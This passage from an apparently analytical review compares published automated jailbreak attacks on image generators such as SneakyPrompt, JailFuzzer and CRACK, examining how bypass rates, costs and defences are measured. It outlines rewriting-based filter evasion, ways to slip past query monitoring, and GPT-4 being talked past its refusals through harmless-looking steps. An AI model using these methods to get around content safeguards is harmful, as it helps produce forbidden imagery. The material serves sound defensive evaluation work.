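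| JailFuzzer (2024) | Stable Diffusion 1.4, built-in filter | 200* | Passed, CLIP similarity above 0.26 | 54 | 7.04 | 100% |
| JailFuzzer (2024) | DALL·E 3 | 100* | Passed, CLIP similarity above 0.26 | 54 | 15.26 | 81.93% |
| PromptTune (2025) | SDXL-Turbo, text classifier | 300 | Passed | 1 | 1 | 74.7% |
| Reason2Attack (2025) | Stable Diffusion 1.4, text and image filters | 400 | Passed, judged harmful by a vision-language model | 6 | 2.5 | 90% |
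| Reason2Attack (2025) | DALL·E 3 | 200 | Passed, judged harmful by a vision-language model | not given | not given | 68% |
| MIND (2026) | Stable Diffusion XL | 95 | Flagged by NudeNet | about 50 | 14.33 | 97.89% |
| JANUS (2026) | Stable Diffusion XL | 200, ten rewordings each | Passed, flagged as harmful | not given | not given | 58.20% |
| CRACK (2026) | DALL·E 3 | 200 | Passed, flagged by NudeNet | 3 rounds | 6† | 39.01% |

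The success rate seems to cover only the prompts that the filter refused in their original wording. The query count covers calls to the attacker's own agents, not requests to the generator.

Few of these rows can be compared directly. The closest pair is SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer on the built-in filter, where both teams used the same prompts and similarity threshold and nearly the same budget. The four DALL·E 3 results aren't comparable because no two of those teams counted successes in the same way, and OpenAI could have changed its filter between the tests.

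### Which prompts go into the rate

Dong and colleagues seem to leave prompts that never needed rewording out of their success rates. JailFuzzer's rates against the text classifier are consistent with a total of 188 prompts, the number that this classifier blocked in Yang and colleagues' test (94% of the collection). On DALL·E 3, counting the 17 prompts that apparently passed unchanged would have raised the rate from 81.93% to 85%.

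Zhang and colleagues tested every prompt, including those that worked without rewriting, so Reason2Attack's 64% success rate on Midjourney should be compared with the original prompts' 50%.

The choice of prompts can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. Jiang and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt against one text classifier with three collections of explicit prompts. SneakyPrompt succeeded for 46% and 51% of the prompts in two collections and for 88% in the third, which consisted of short captions. The classifier blocked 85% to 90% of each collection in its original wording, so the captions weren't easier to get past it to begin with.

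### Three meanings of success

Deng and Chen, as well as Jiang and colleagues, count a reworded prompt as a success if it passes the filter. Yang and colleagues define their bypass rate the same way, although their program searches for a picture with a similarity of at least 0.26. Dong and colleagues count a success only if the picture's similarity exceeds 0.26.

In *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, Wen and colleagues instead require a classifier, either NudeNet or Q16, to find the picture harmful.

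Suppose the target prompt is "a cat asleep on a windowsill" and the service returns a cushion on a windowsill. The prompt counts as a success under the loosest definition because it got past the safeguards. The image may also reach the CLIP similarity threshold because the windowsill matches. A cat detector would reject the cushion but accept a cat on a garden wall, which might fall below the CLIP threshold. A classifier can therefore be stricter than CLIP similarity for some images and more lenient for others.

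The definition of success can change a result greatly. PromptTune's success rate against the text classifier drops from about 75% to 8% if the picture has to be harmful. For MIND on commercial services, requiring a CLIP similarity of 0.26 in addition to NudeNet's classification lowered the rates by 11 to 14 percentage points.

Papers also use "CLIP similarity" to mean different things. Wen and colleagues report an average of 0.36 for CRACK on explicit prompts, well above the 0.298 that Yang and colleagues measured for images Stable Diffusion generated from the target prompts with no filter. CRACK's score compares the image with the reworded prompt rather than the target prompt, so an image can score well without showing what the target prompt described.

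### Raising the similarity threshold

Dong and colleagues ran JailFuzzer against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter with five different thresholds and changed nothing else.

| Required CLIP similarity | Bypass rate | Mean queries | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 100% | 4.05 | 120.75 |
| 0.24 | 100% | 4.80 | 120.11 |
| 0.26 | 100% | 7.04 | 113.82 |
| 0.28 | 95.41% | 11.75 | 109.35 |
| 0.30 | 90.82% | 23.16 | 108.91 |

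Raising the threshold from its lowest to its highest value made each search nearly six times as long but lowered the images' FID, a measure of their distance from the target set, by only about a tenth. The true increase in search length may be larger, because the average may leave out failed searches. The success rates are consistent with a set of 109 prompts, ten of which failed at a threshold of 0.30. If the average leaves out those ten searches and each used its full budget of 54 queries, the attacker used about 29 queries per success.

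When Yang and colleagues raised SneakyPrompt's threshold over the same range, the one-time bypass rate didn't change, because it counts any prompt that gets past the safeguards, regardless of the threshold. Two teams that define success differently could therefore raise the threshold by the same amount, and only one would report a lower success rate.

### How older attacks did in CRACK's tests

Developers of a new attack usually rerun older ones for comparison. The table compares the original one-time results for JailFuzzer and SneakyPrompt with those Wen and colleagues got using the same set of explicit prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. JailFuzzer's original figures come from runs with LLaVA as the rewriter.

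| Filter | JailFuzzer, original | JailFuzzer, retest | SneakyPrompt, original | SneakyPrompt, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-and-image filter | 100% | 13.16% | 100% | 33.63% |
| Word list | 100% | 19.03% | 100% | 56.96% |
| Text classifier | 88.30% | 56.31% | 78.84% | 62.36% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 56.13% | 100% | 85.63% |
| Image classifier using CLIP | 100% | 63.12% | 100% | 61.03% |

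In the first row, the original tests probably used one filter, Stable Diffusion's built-in one, where the retests used two. The fall from 100% to 13% is therefore less alarming than it would be if both had tested the built-in filter alone. Wen and colleagues kept the built-in filter on in every test and added another. They give a source for each of the other four added filters but not for the text-and-image filter in this row, so it could be the built-in filter under another name. If so, this row should have the highest retest rates, because every other row adds an obstacle. Instead, it has the lowest for both attacks.

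The criterion for success also changed. In the retests, NudeNet had to find nudity in a picture that the built-in filter had already accepted. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, because the built-in filter is supposed to block explicit pictures. The judge can't explain the whole gap, because CRACK itself reached 76.35% under the same rule in the first row's test. But it probably explains much of it, since JailFuzzer reached 55.01% against the same pair of filters when the prompts were about violence, gore and discrimination and Q16 was the judge.

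JailFuzzer's poor retest result against the word list fits neither explanation, and a fault in the retest or a misprint seems more likely than a real weakness in the method. In the original test, the word list was the easiest filter to get past, taking about three queries. In the retest, JailFuzzer did far worse against it than against the text classifier, although the built-in filter and the judge were the same for both. Its successful prompts worked again 89.63% of the time with the text classifier in place but only 10.03% of the time with the word list, even though a word list that passes a prompt once will pass it every time.

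The paper has other, similar slips. Its text gives CRACK's rate in the first row's test as 66.35%, ten points lower than the rate in its table. The text also gives SneakyPrompt's 33.63% as the best result among the older attacks, but the table lists 43.13% for Ring-A-Bell, which builds its prompts from optimised strings of tokens. The retest rates are a useful sign that the original figures depend on their test conditions, but I wouldn't use them to rank the attacks.

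A tight query budget doesn't seem to be the cause, because Wen and colleagues report about 30 queries for JailFuzzer and up to 40 for SneakyPrompt, several times the averages in the original tests on the built-in filter.

### Whether researchers favour weak competitors

Researchers who publish a new attack have an interest in the older ones doing badly. Even without bad faith, their comparisons can favor the new attack, because they spend months adjusting their own program and may run the others with default settings, against filters those programs were never adjusted for. CRACK came first in all 18 one-time comparisons in its developers' main table.

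Other retests suggest that an interest in promoting a competing program doesn't by itself produce a low rate. Dong and colleagues also had such an interest, yet they found that SneakyPrompt got past Stable Diffusion's filters at high rates. Jiang and colleagues, who include three of SneakyPrompt's developers, tested it on a newer image model and measured success rates of 100% against a word list and 97% to 100% against an image filter. Both teams counted successes in roughly the original way. SneakyPrompt's results therefore seem repeatable under similar rules, so its low rates in CRACK's tests are more likely due to the new criterion and the extra filter.

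The retests of MMA-Diffusion don't fit the suspicion either. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 4% against a text classifier combined with an image filter, and Jiang and colleagues measured 0% to 5% against a text classifier alone. Wen and colleagues reported 60% to 77% against a text classifier combined with the built-in filter, although a lower figure would have made CRACK look better by comparison. MMA-Diffusion can alter an input picture as well as a prompt, so the teams may have run different versions of it.

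The gap is just as wide on DALL·E 3, even though testers did not have to add a filter. JailFuzzer's success rate was 81.93% in Dong and colleagues' own test and 12.36% in the retest with explicit prompts. The two tests again used different success criteria, and OpenAI had time to change its safeguards between them. Dong and colleagues had also asked the service not to rewrite their prompts. A retest without that request would put JailFuzzer at a disadvantage, and the omission could affect the results more than any difference between the two programs.

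### What a query count leaves out

Query counts normally cover only requests to the image generator, so an attack with a low count may still need a lot of computation or training. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell send no requests to the generator while they write a prompt, but Jiang and colleagues timed them at about 22 and 15 minutes per prompt on one graphics card, compared with under four seconds for an untrained language model. PromptTune's count of one query per target leaves out the roughly 132,000 pictures requested for its training.

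Papers also differ in how they count failed attacks. Reason2Attack counts each failure as six queries and reports an average of 2.5. Leaving out the failures would lower the average to about 2.1, while dividing all the queries by the number of successes would raise it to 2.8. The differences grow when more attacks fail or the query limit is higher.

The number of queries also varies widely between searches, which an average doesn't show. JailFuzzer averaged 15.26 queries on DALL·E 3 with a standard deviation of 18.81, so many searches must have been short and a few very long. An attacker who allowed 15 queries for each target prompt would often run out.

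One query can also return several pictures, as in Reason2Attack. Query counts don't distinguish accepted requests from refused ones, which are more likely to get an account suspended.

### What repeated tries add

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try is independent and succeeds 64% of the time, as reported for DACA on Midjourney, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 0.36³ ≈ 95.3%. Developers who allow a few tries can therefore report a very high success rate per target prompt for an attack with a modest rate per try.

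The formula assumes that every target prompt is equally difficult. Deng and Chen's rates on Midjourney were 80% each for violence and discrimination, 60% each for gore and crime, and 40% for erotic content. Applying the formula to each category separately and averaging the results gives 92.8%. Prompts within a category also differ in difficulty, which lowers the figure further. In the extreme case, where each target prompt either always works or never does, extra tries leave the rate at 64%.

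If each try succeeds with probability p, which varies between target prompts, the share of prompts that fail all n tries is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the prompts. This is at least as large as (1 − p)ⁿ calculated from the average p, because the easy prompts succeed early and the later tries go mostly to the difficult ones.

Later queries can be much less successful than the first. Reason2Attack succeeded for about 60% of target prompts with one query and 90% with six. If every query had an independent 60% chance of success, six would have succeeded for 99.6%. The five additional queries solved three quarters of the 40% of prompts that remained after the first, which corresponds to a success rate of about 24% per query.

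Programs that learn from refusals can do better than this, because their later tries aren't just repeats of the first. JailFuzzer solved a larger share of the remaining prompts in its third loop than in its second. For these programs, the formula's estimate could be too low as well as too high.

In the main table, Reason2Attack's 90% success rate allows up to six tries, while DACA's 74.8% allows one. Reason2Attack's single-try rate of 60% is a fairer comparison with DACA's, although the targets and criteria still differ.

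### From queries to money

At Deng and Chen's price of 3.5 cents per prompt with GPT-4, six prompts for one target would cost 21 cents. Sixty prompts, the most that SneakyPrompt's query budget allows, would cost $2.10. Neither figure includes the image service's own charges.

The cost of a successful picture is the cost of a try divided by the success rate, so it depends on what counts as success. The table shows this cost for three estimates of DACA's success rate on DALL·E 3, at 3.5 cents per try.

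| What counts as a success | Rate | Writing cost per success | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt passed | 74.8% | 4.7 cents | 1.3 |
| It passed, and about half of the accepted pictures were harmful | about 37% | 9.4 cents | 2.7 |
| It passed, and Q16 or NudeNet flagged the picture | about 15% | 23 cents | 6.7 |

The last row uses the success rate from Wen and colleagues' retest and assumes that their prompts cost the same to write. Each success costs about five times as much under the strictest criterion as under the loosest, and requires about five times as many requests, so if an image service charged more than 3.5 cents per picture, its fees would make up most of the total cost.

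## Which defences hold against automated rewriting

A defence can be useful without stopping every reworded prompt. If it doubles the number of requests an attacker needs for each successful picture, it also doubles the attacker's bill and leaves more refusals on their account. But a filter that refuses more attacks usually also refuses more harmless requests from other customers. Researchers who develop attacks often test how a defence affects the attacker, but rarely test how many harmless requests it refuses.

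### Checking the wording

SneakyPrompt often replaces a forbidden word with fragments that aren't in any dictionary. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a filter that blocks any prompt containing a non-English word. They then adapted the attack to choose replacements from the 10,000 most common English words, which still allows a trillion three-word sequences.

Adding the word check to Stable Diffusion's built-in filter left the bypass rate at 100% and raised the average number of queries from 9.51 to 12.65. The bypass rate fell only against the text classifier, from 78.84% to 73.61%. The word check worked much better against TextBugger, an older attack that alters letters, cutting its bypass rate from 100% to 36.38%.

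Yang and colleagues didn't test the word check on harmless prompts, but it would shut out anyone who writes in another language and reject many names of people and places. Those are serious drawbacks for a defence that makes SneakyPrompt send only about three more queries.

A perplexity limit is meant to catch prompts that pass a dictionary check but make no sense, such as one with three random English words in place of "cat". Dong and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of prompts that several attacks had written for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. The average was about 860 for SneakyPrompt, 42 for DACA and 38 for JailFuzzer. Across all the models and filters in the study, SneakyPrompt's averages were at least 338 and DACA's were at most 80, so a limit between the two should catch many of SneakyPrompt's prompts and few of DACA's.

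Dong and colleagues set their perplexity limit at the highest value among their explicit target prompts, and JailFuzzer still succeeded every time. They don't report testing SneakyPrompt against the same limit, which would have shown whether the defence works on the attack it is best suited to stop.

It is also unclear how the limit would affect ordinary customers, because GPT-3.5 wrote the target prompts in fluent sentences. Many people type image prompts as strings of keywords, such as a subject, a style and a camera lens, and a language model may assign these a probability nearly as low as that of SneakyPrompt's output. Attackers can also build the check into their search. *AutoPrompt* (2025) describes a program that penalises both high perplexity and banned words while a language model writes its prompts.

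SmoothLLM, a defence designed for chatbots, makes several copies of a prompt and changes some characters at random in each. Attacks that rely on strings of odd tokens tend to fail after such changes, while a legitimate request usually still works with a few typing errors. Dong and colleagues adapted the defence to image generators by deciding whether an attack had succeeded based on whether the built-in filter flagged the results. They tested three kinds of change: inserting characters, swapping them for others, and overwriting a continuous stretch of text.

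| Defence added to the built-in filter | JailFuzzer's bypass rate | Average queries | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.04 | 113.82 |
| Perplexity limit | 100% | 7.76 | 115.17 |
| SmoothLLM, inserted characters | 92% | 13.72 | 142.36 |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 88% | 12.50 | 133.84 |
| SmoothLLM, overwritten stretch | 94% | 11.57 | 131.29 |

SmoothLLM stopped few attacks, but it nearly doubled their length and made the resulting pictures less like the target. JailFuzzer's prompts probably still work because they are ordinary sentences, which remain readable with a few wrong letters. A provider using SmoothLLM to draw five noisy versions of every request would need about five times the computing power, and its honest customers would get pictures based on misspelled prompts unless it also drew a clean version.

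### Reading for meaning

In Deng and Chen's informal test, more than 95% of DACA's prompts still passed after being summarised, although summarising a long prompt before checking it should in principle undo DACA's padding. The test presumably used prompts that had already succeeded, because only about three quarters of DACA's full prompts passed DALL·E 3 in the main experiment, even with the best rewriter. It shows that summarising rarely helps a filter catch such prompts, but it can't show that summarising makes a filter weaker.

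The result makes sense if the summariser only shortens the text. A summary of DACA's kitchen scene would mention two animals moving in the same direction, because the prompt never mentions a chase. The filter would do better with a model that works out what the finished picture would show and judges that description. This takes more computation than a word list, and it can wrongly flag harmless scenes that sound suspicious.

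A filter that checks one message at a time has a similar problem when an attacker spreads the description over a conversation. Zhao and colleagues propose moving the check to the point where the service combines the messages into a single request. The filter then checks whatever the service has kept or retrieved, whether that is the whole conversation, a summary or a few relevant messages. The service has to assemble this material anyway to draw the picture, so the check should add little work.

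Some newer defences avoid outright refusals so as not to block honest users. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes one that tries to recognise unsafe prompts, then still produces an image if it has flagged a harmless one by mistake. In its tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, every harmless prompt returned an image, and the match between prompt and image hardly changed. Several other external defences reduced the share of harmless prompts that produced an image.

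Very low rates of wrongful refusal need checking, however, because they can result from how the test examples were chosen. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses an experiment on guardrails for AI models that reported a false-positive rate of 0.0–0.4%. Its designers had kept only harmless images that the guard already accepted and had replaced any text that set off a false alarm, which made a rate near zero almost certain.

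### Changing the model or the prompt

A provider can also alter the image model so that it no longer draws certain things. A request for a cat on a windowsill might then produce an empty windowsill. UCE edits the parts of the model that link words to visual content. SafeGen changes how the model handles the picture itself, so the defence depends less on the prompt. POSI has a language model rewrite each prompt into a safe one, without changing the image model.

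UCE, SafeGen and POSI don't refuse requests, so Dong and colleagues had to adapt JailFuzzer. Once a picture was similar enough to the target, the program also checked it for harmful content with NudeNet and Q16, and kept rewriting the prompt if it found none. JailFuzzer got past UCE in 94% of cases, with an average of 5.54 queries, SafeGen in 82%, with 16.72, and POSI in 81%, with 12.55.

Dong and colleagues conclude that removing concepts already works better than ordinary filters, but the results only partly support this. SafeGen did better than the built-in filter, which JailFuzzer always got past. But JailFuzzer got past an ordinary text classifier only 82% to 88% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the rewriter, and UCE did worse than that classifier. The comparison also favours UCE and SafeGen, because an attack on them succeeded only if it also produced an image that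 the detectors classified as harmful.

The ability to retry may matter a great deal. PromptTune, which got one attempt per prompt, barely moved the pictures from a model treated with MACE towards the target. JailFuzzer could check each picture and try again if it was harmless. No experiment has tested both attacks on the same altered model, so the difference in results could also come from the methods used to remove concepts from the models.

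Removing a concept from a model affects every customer. Removing cats, for example, makes the model less useful to a veterinary publisher and may also make it draw lions badly. A provider can exempt a trusted customer from a filter but can't easily restore a removed concept for that customer alone.

Rewriting prompts is more flexible, but it has to preserve the meaning of honest requests while changing the meaning of harmful ones. *DiSCO* (2026) states this as an optimisation problem. The defence changes the prompt to move the expected pictures away from unsafe regions, while keeping a measure of similarity to the original meaning above a threshold τ. Raising τ means fewer honest customers get a picture they didn't ask for, but it leaves less room to make harmful prompts safe.

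*InGuard* (2026) describes a three-part safeguard that runs inside the generator without changing the model's weights. One part grades the vector that the text encoder produces from the prompt, another alters the vectors of risky prompts, and a third inspects an estimate of the picture before it is finished. On five open models, the system reached a safety rate of 97.9–98.8% and disturbed harmless requests 57.5–73.5% less than a conventional guardrail outside the generator.

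Stopping halfway through generating a forbidden image saves some of the computation needed to finish it. But the benchmark behind these rates uses prompts generated from real images, and InGuard's developers say they still have to make the system robust to adversarial rewriting. The 98% therefore doesn't show how well InGuard would do against JailFuzzer.

### Checking the finished picture

An attack succeeds only if the image shows the prohibited content, however the prompt describes it. A check on the image therefore doesn't have to anticipate every wording, and it applies equally to a single prompt, a long conversation and a series of edits.

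This advantage hardly appeared in the tests on open models. JailFuzzer got past both image classifiers for sexual content every time, while the text classifier stopped more than a tenth of its prompts in most runs. This is probably because the image classifiers were small and easy to confuse. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that image services are weaker than chatbots because image moderators perform worse than text moderators.

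Adding an image filter to a text filter still makes random paraphrasing much less likely to succeed. Based on the experiment with random paraphrases in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, an attacker would need roughly 8 paraphrases for one success against a text filter, 37 with an image filter added, and 250 with a third filter that compares the text with the image. Attacks that are adjusted after each failure need far fewer.

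OpenAI has published figures for a much stronger set of checks. In Images 2.5, language models first screen the request. A separate model, trained to reason about a prompt's intent and the company's policies, then checks all text and images that enter the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives some results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release.

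| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The system relies on blocking far more for sexual content than for the other categories, where most prompts produced harmless pictures. If every blocked request would have led to an unsafe picture, the checks stopped about 99% of unsafe pictures in the sexual category but 78% in the wrongdoing category. OpenAI doesn't separate requests blocked before a picture was generated from those blocked afterwards, so the table can't show how much the picture check contributes.

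Some of these rates depend on very few pictures. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, one of which produced an unsafe picture that reached the user. With so few cases, the true rate for such prompts could be nearly 3%. The percentages for Images 2.0 would correspond to four such pictures from the same set. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the versions in any category.

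The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas an automated rewriter tries again. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance, 60 attempts would succeed at least once for

1 − 0.9891⁶⁰ ≈ 48%

of target prompts. The real figure could be lower, because some targets may never work, or higher, because a program that learns improves on blind repetition.

The choice of attack can greatly change the result. OpenAI's own test gave a rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0. Ye and colleagues, who split an edit between text and an accompanying picture, got harmful results from 62.14% of their requests to GPT Image 2, presumably the same model. The safeguards of Images 2.5 analyse the prompt and input picture together, which is the right way to look for this attack, but OpenAI doesn't report testing them against it.

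Picture checks slow every request a little, and they make some customers wait before refusing them. At 4 billion images a week, even a check that wrongly blocked one harmless picture in a thousand would block 4 million. OpenAI's card gives no rate of wrongful refusals.

### Watching the account

A program that searches for an adversarial prompt triggers repeated refusals, which the provider can act on even if it can't judge every prompt correctly. Dong and colleagues recommend blocking users who repeatedly set off the filter, but they don't test this. The SneakyPrompt, DACA and Reason2Attack papers don't test it either. But Zhang and colleagues limited Reason2Attack to six queries partly because longer runs are easier to detect, and Yang and colleagues list avoiding detection as an advantage of re-using prompts.

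The most closely related tests come from research on image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph submits many slightly altered copies and checks how each is labelled. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes storing each account's past queries and looking for series of similar ones. The defence turns every query into a vector or a set of fingerprints, compares it with the stored ones, and raises an alarm if the similarity passes a threshold.

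*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites Blacklight, a defence that detects similar queries and reduced the success of some leading attacks to 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes how later attackers adjusted the size and direction of their changes so that no two queries were similar enough to be detected.

An image generator's provider could easily notice SneakyPrompt in its query log, because most of the attempts at the windowsill prompt would share five of the six original words. JailFuzzer rewrites whole sentences, so the provider would have to compare meanings instead of words. DACA writes its prompt without contacting the service, so the log would contain no trace of the search.

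Defences that look for series of similar queries can mistake honest customers for attackers, and this is a bigger problem for image generators than for classifiers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that a series of similar but harmless pictures, such as stills from a security camera, can look like an attack. People using an image generator often send ten versions of a prompt just to get the lighting right. A provider would do better to count only the similar prompts that it has refused.

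A rough calculation shows whom a limit on refusals would affect. If each request passes with probability p and the provider suspends the account after k refusals, the attacker can expect

k · p / (1 − p)

accepted requests before the suspension. With a limit of ten refusals, DACA would get about 30 prompts past DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 as the rewriter, and about nine with Qwen-14B. JailFuzzer averaged more than 13 queries per success there. If all its unsuccessful queries were refusals, it would on average lose the account before its first success.

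The limit would also need a time window. If the filter wrongly refuses 2% of an honest customer's requests, that customer will get ten refusals in about 500 requests, which a busy designer could make within weeks. Attackers can get around the limit by opening several accounts, so its strength depends on how hard it is to open a new one.

*AdvQDet* (2024) lists several alternatives to suspension, including rejecting the query, slowing the user down, and returning the stored answer to an earlier, similar query. Returning the stored answer gives an attacker no new information. With a classifier, it also does honest users little harm, because two similar photographs usually deserve the same label. But with an image generator, a designer who has just changed the lighting in a prompt would be annoyed to get the old picture back.

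A provider can also make its refusals less informative by using the same message for every filter. The closest test used a version of MIND that was given only the success or failure of each attempt. Its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points, and it needed nine more queries per prompt. That slows attackers who rely on identifying which filter blocked them, but SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer work without that information. Honest users would also lose the explanation that helps them correct a harmless prompt.

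### When the rewriter refuses

Companies can make their large language models refuse to write adversarial prompts. Wen and colleagues, for example, left GPT-4 and Qwen 3 out of CRACK because those models' built-in safeguards limit how they handle sensitive content.

Language models don't dependably refuse to write these prompts. GPT-4 wrote them for Deng and Chen, who split the work into small steps and gave harmless-looking explanations. Dong and colleagues also point to earlier research in which fine-tuning or a few examples overcame a model's training to refuse.

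Even if a language model refused every request to rewrite a prompt for an attack, this would protect image generators only to the extent that other available models are worse at rewriting. In DACA's tests on DALL·E 3, an attacker using Qwen-14B instead of GPT-4 would have needed less than one extra submission per accepted prompt. Training can also make up for a model's small size, as in Reason2Attack, whose rewriter has only 8 billion parameters.

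CRACK ran on DeepSeek V3, a large model that anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw the copies that people already have, and no company sees the requests of someone who runs such a model at home. Refusals by hosted chatbots therefore mostly stop people who lack the skill or the hardware to use an open model, and those people can still use hand-written workarounds.

Stricter refusals would also get in the way of people who test filters for a living, because their requests look just like an attacker's.

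### What the services run now

Attackers can no longer use most of the hosted generators tested in the early experiments. Notebookcheck confirms that OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on schedule in May 2026. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI set August 30 as the retirement date for the separate DALL·E tool in ChatGPT. OpenAI also plans to shut down one of their successors, gpt-image-1-mini, on December 1, 2026, and recommends the 2.6 models as replacements.

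The safeguards have changed more gradually. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes its safeguards as an extension of those in Images 1.5, and the card for Images 2.5 refers back to 2.0. An attack that exploits a basic weakness could therefore still work on later models.

OpenAI also marks the pictures that Images 2.5 generates, using provenance data in the standard C2PA format and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Neither stops a reworded prompt from working, but they can help show later that a convincing fake came from OpenAI's generator, which matters most for pictures of real people.

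The evidence for Google and Midjourney comes from outside tests. Gemini-3-pro resisted MIND better than the other two commercial services in that study, but most of the attacks on it still succeeded. The appeals Midjourney allowed in 2023 helped users whose harmless prompts set off the filter, but they also gave attackers a second chance to get a prompt through.

Researchers usually tell a company about a weakness before or soon after they publish it. Midjourney's filter became stricter after Ba and colleagues' report, while OpenAI never answered the one about SneakyPrompt. Deng and Chen write that they informed the "relevant stakeholders" about DACA, but don't name the stakeholders or mention a reply. Dong and colleagues don't mention informing OpenAI about JailFuzzer, even though they tested it on DALL·E 3 and published their code.

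### Running the attack before release

A provider can run the same loop on its own generator and fix the weaknesses it finds. FLIRT, which Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example. A language model writes a prompt, the image model draws it, and a classifier scores the picture for harmful content. FLIRT then adds the prompts that produced harmful pictures to the examples the language model uses to write new ones. JailFuzzer's memory works in much the same way.

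*AutoPrompt* describes a later tool for the same purpose. It looks for endings to harmless prompts that make the image model draw something unsafe. It alternates between searching for these endings and training the language model on the successful ones, which gradually reduces the searching needed.

Unlike an outside attacker, the provider pays only for computing time, can't lose its account, and can see which check stopped each request. It can also switch the checks off one at a time, which would show what CRACK and MIND try to guess.

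People still find many of the attacks used to test defences. OpenAI (2025) asked outside testers to try to get around the safeguards of GPT-4o's image generator by hand. It then turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test and ran its safety system on them again. One score measured how often the system avoided producing forbidden pictures, and the other measured how often it avoided refusing acceptable requests. The second score is needed because a filter could do well on the first by refusing nearly everything.

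A test with stored prompts shows whether an update has reopened an old gap. It can't find new gaps, because the prompts aren't adapted to the new filter. To find those, the provider has to run an adaptive rewriter again after each change.

A provider can also train its filter on prompts that get past it, as Yang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both suggest. Dong and colleagues doubt that any set of examples could cover every rewording, and they expect attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other. Retraining would still force an attacker to repeat some of the work, and blocking one shared prompt could create far more work for its users than for the provider.
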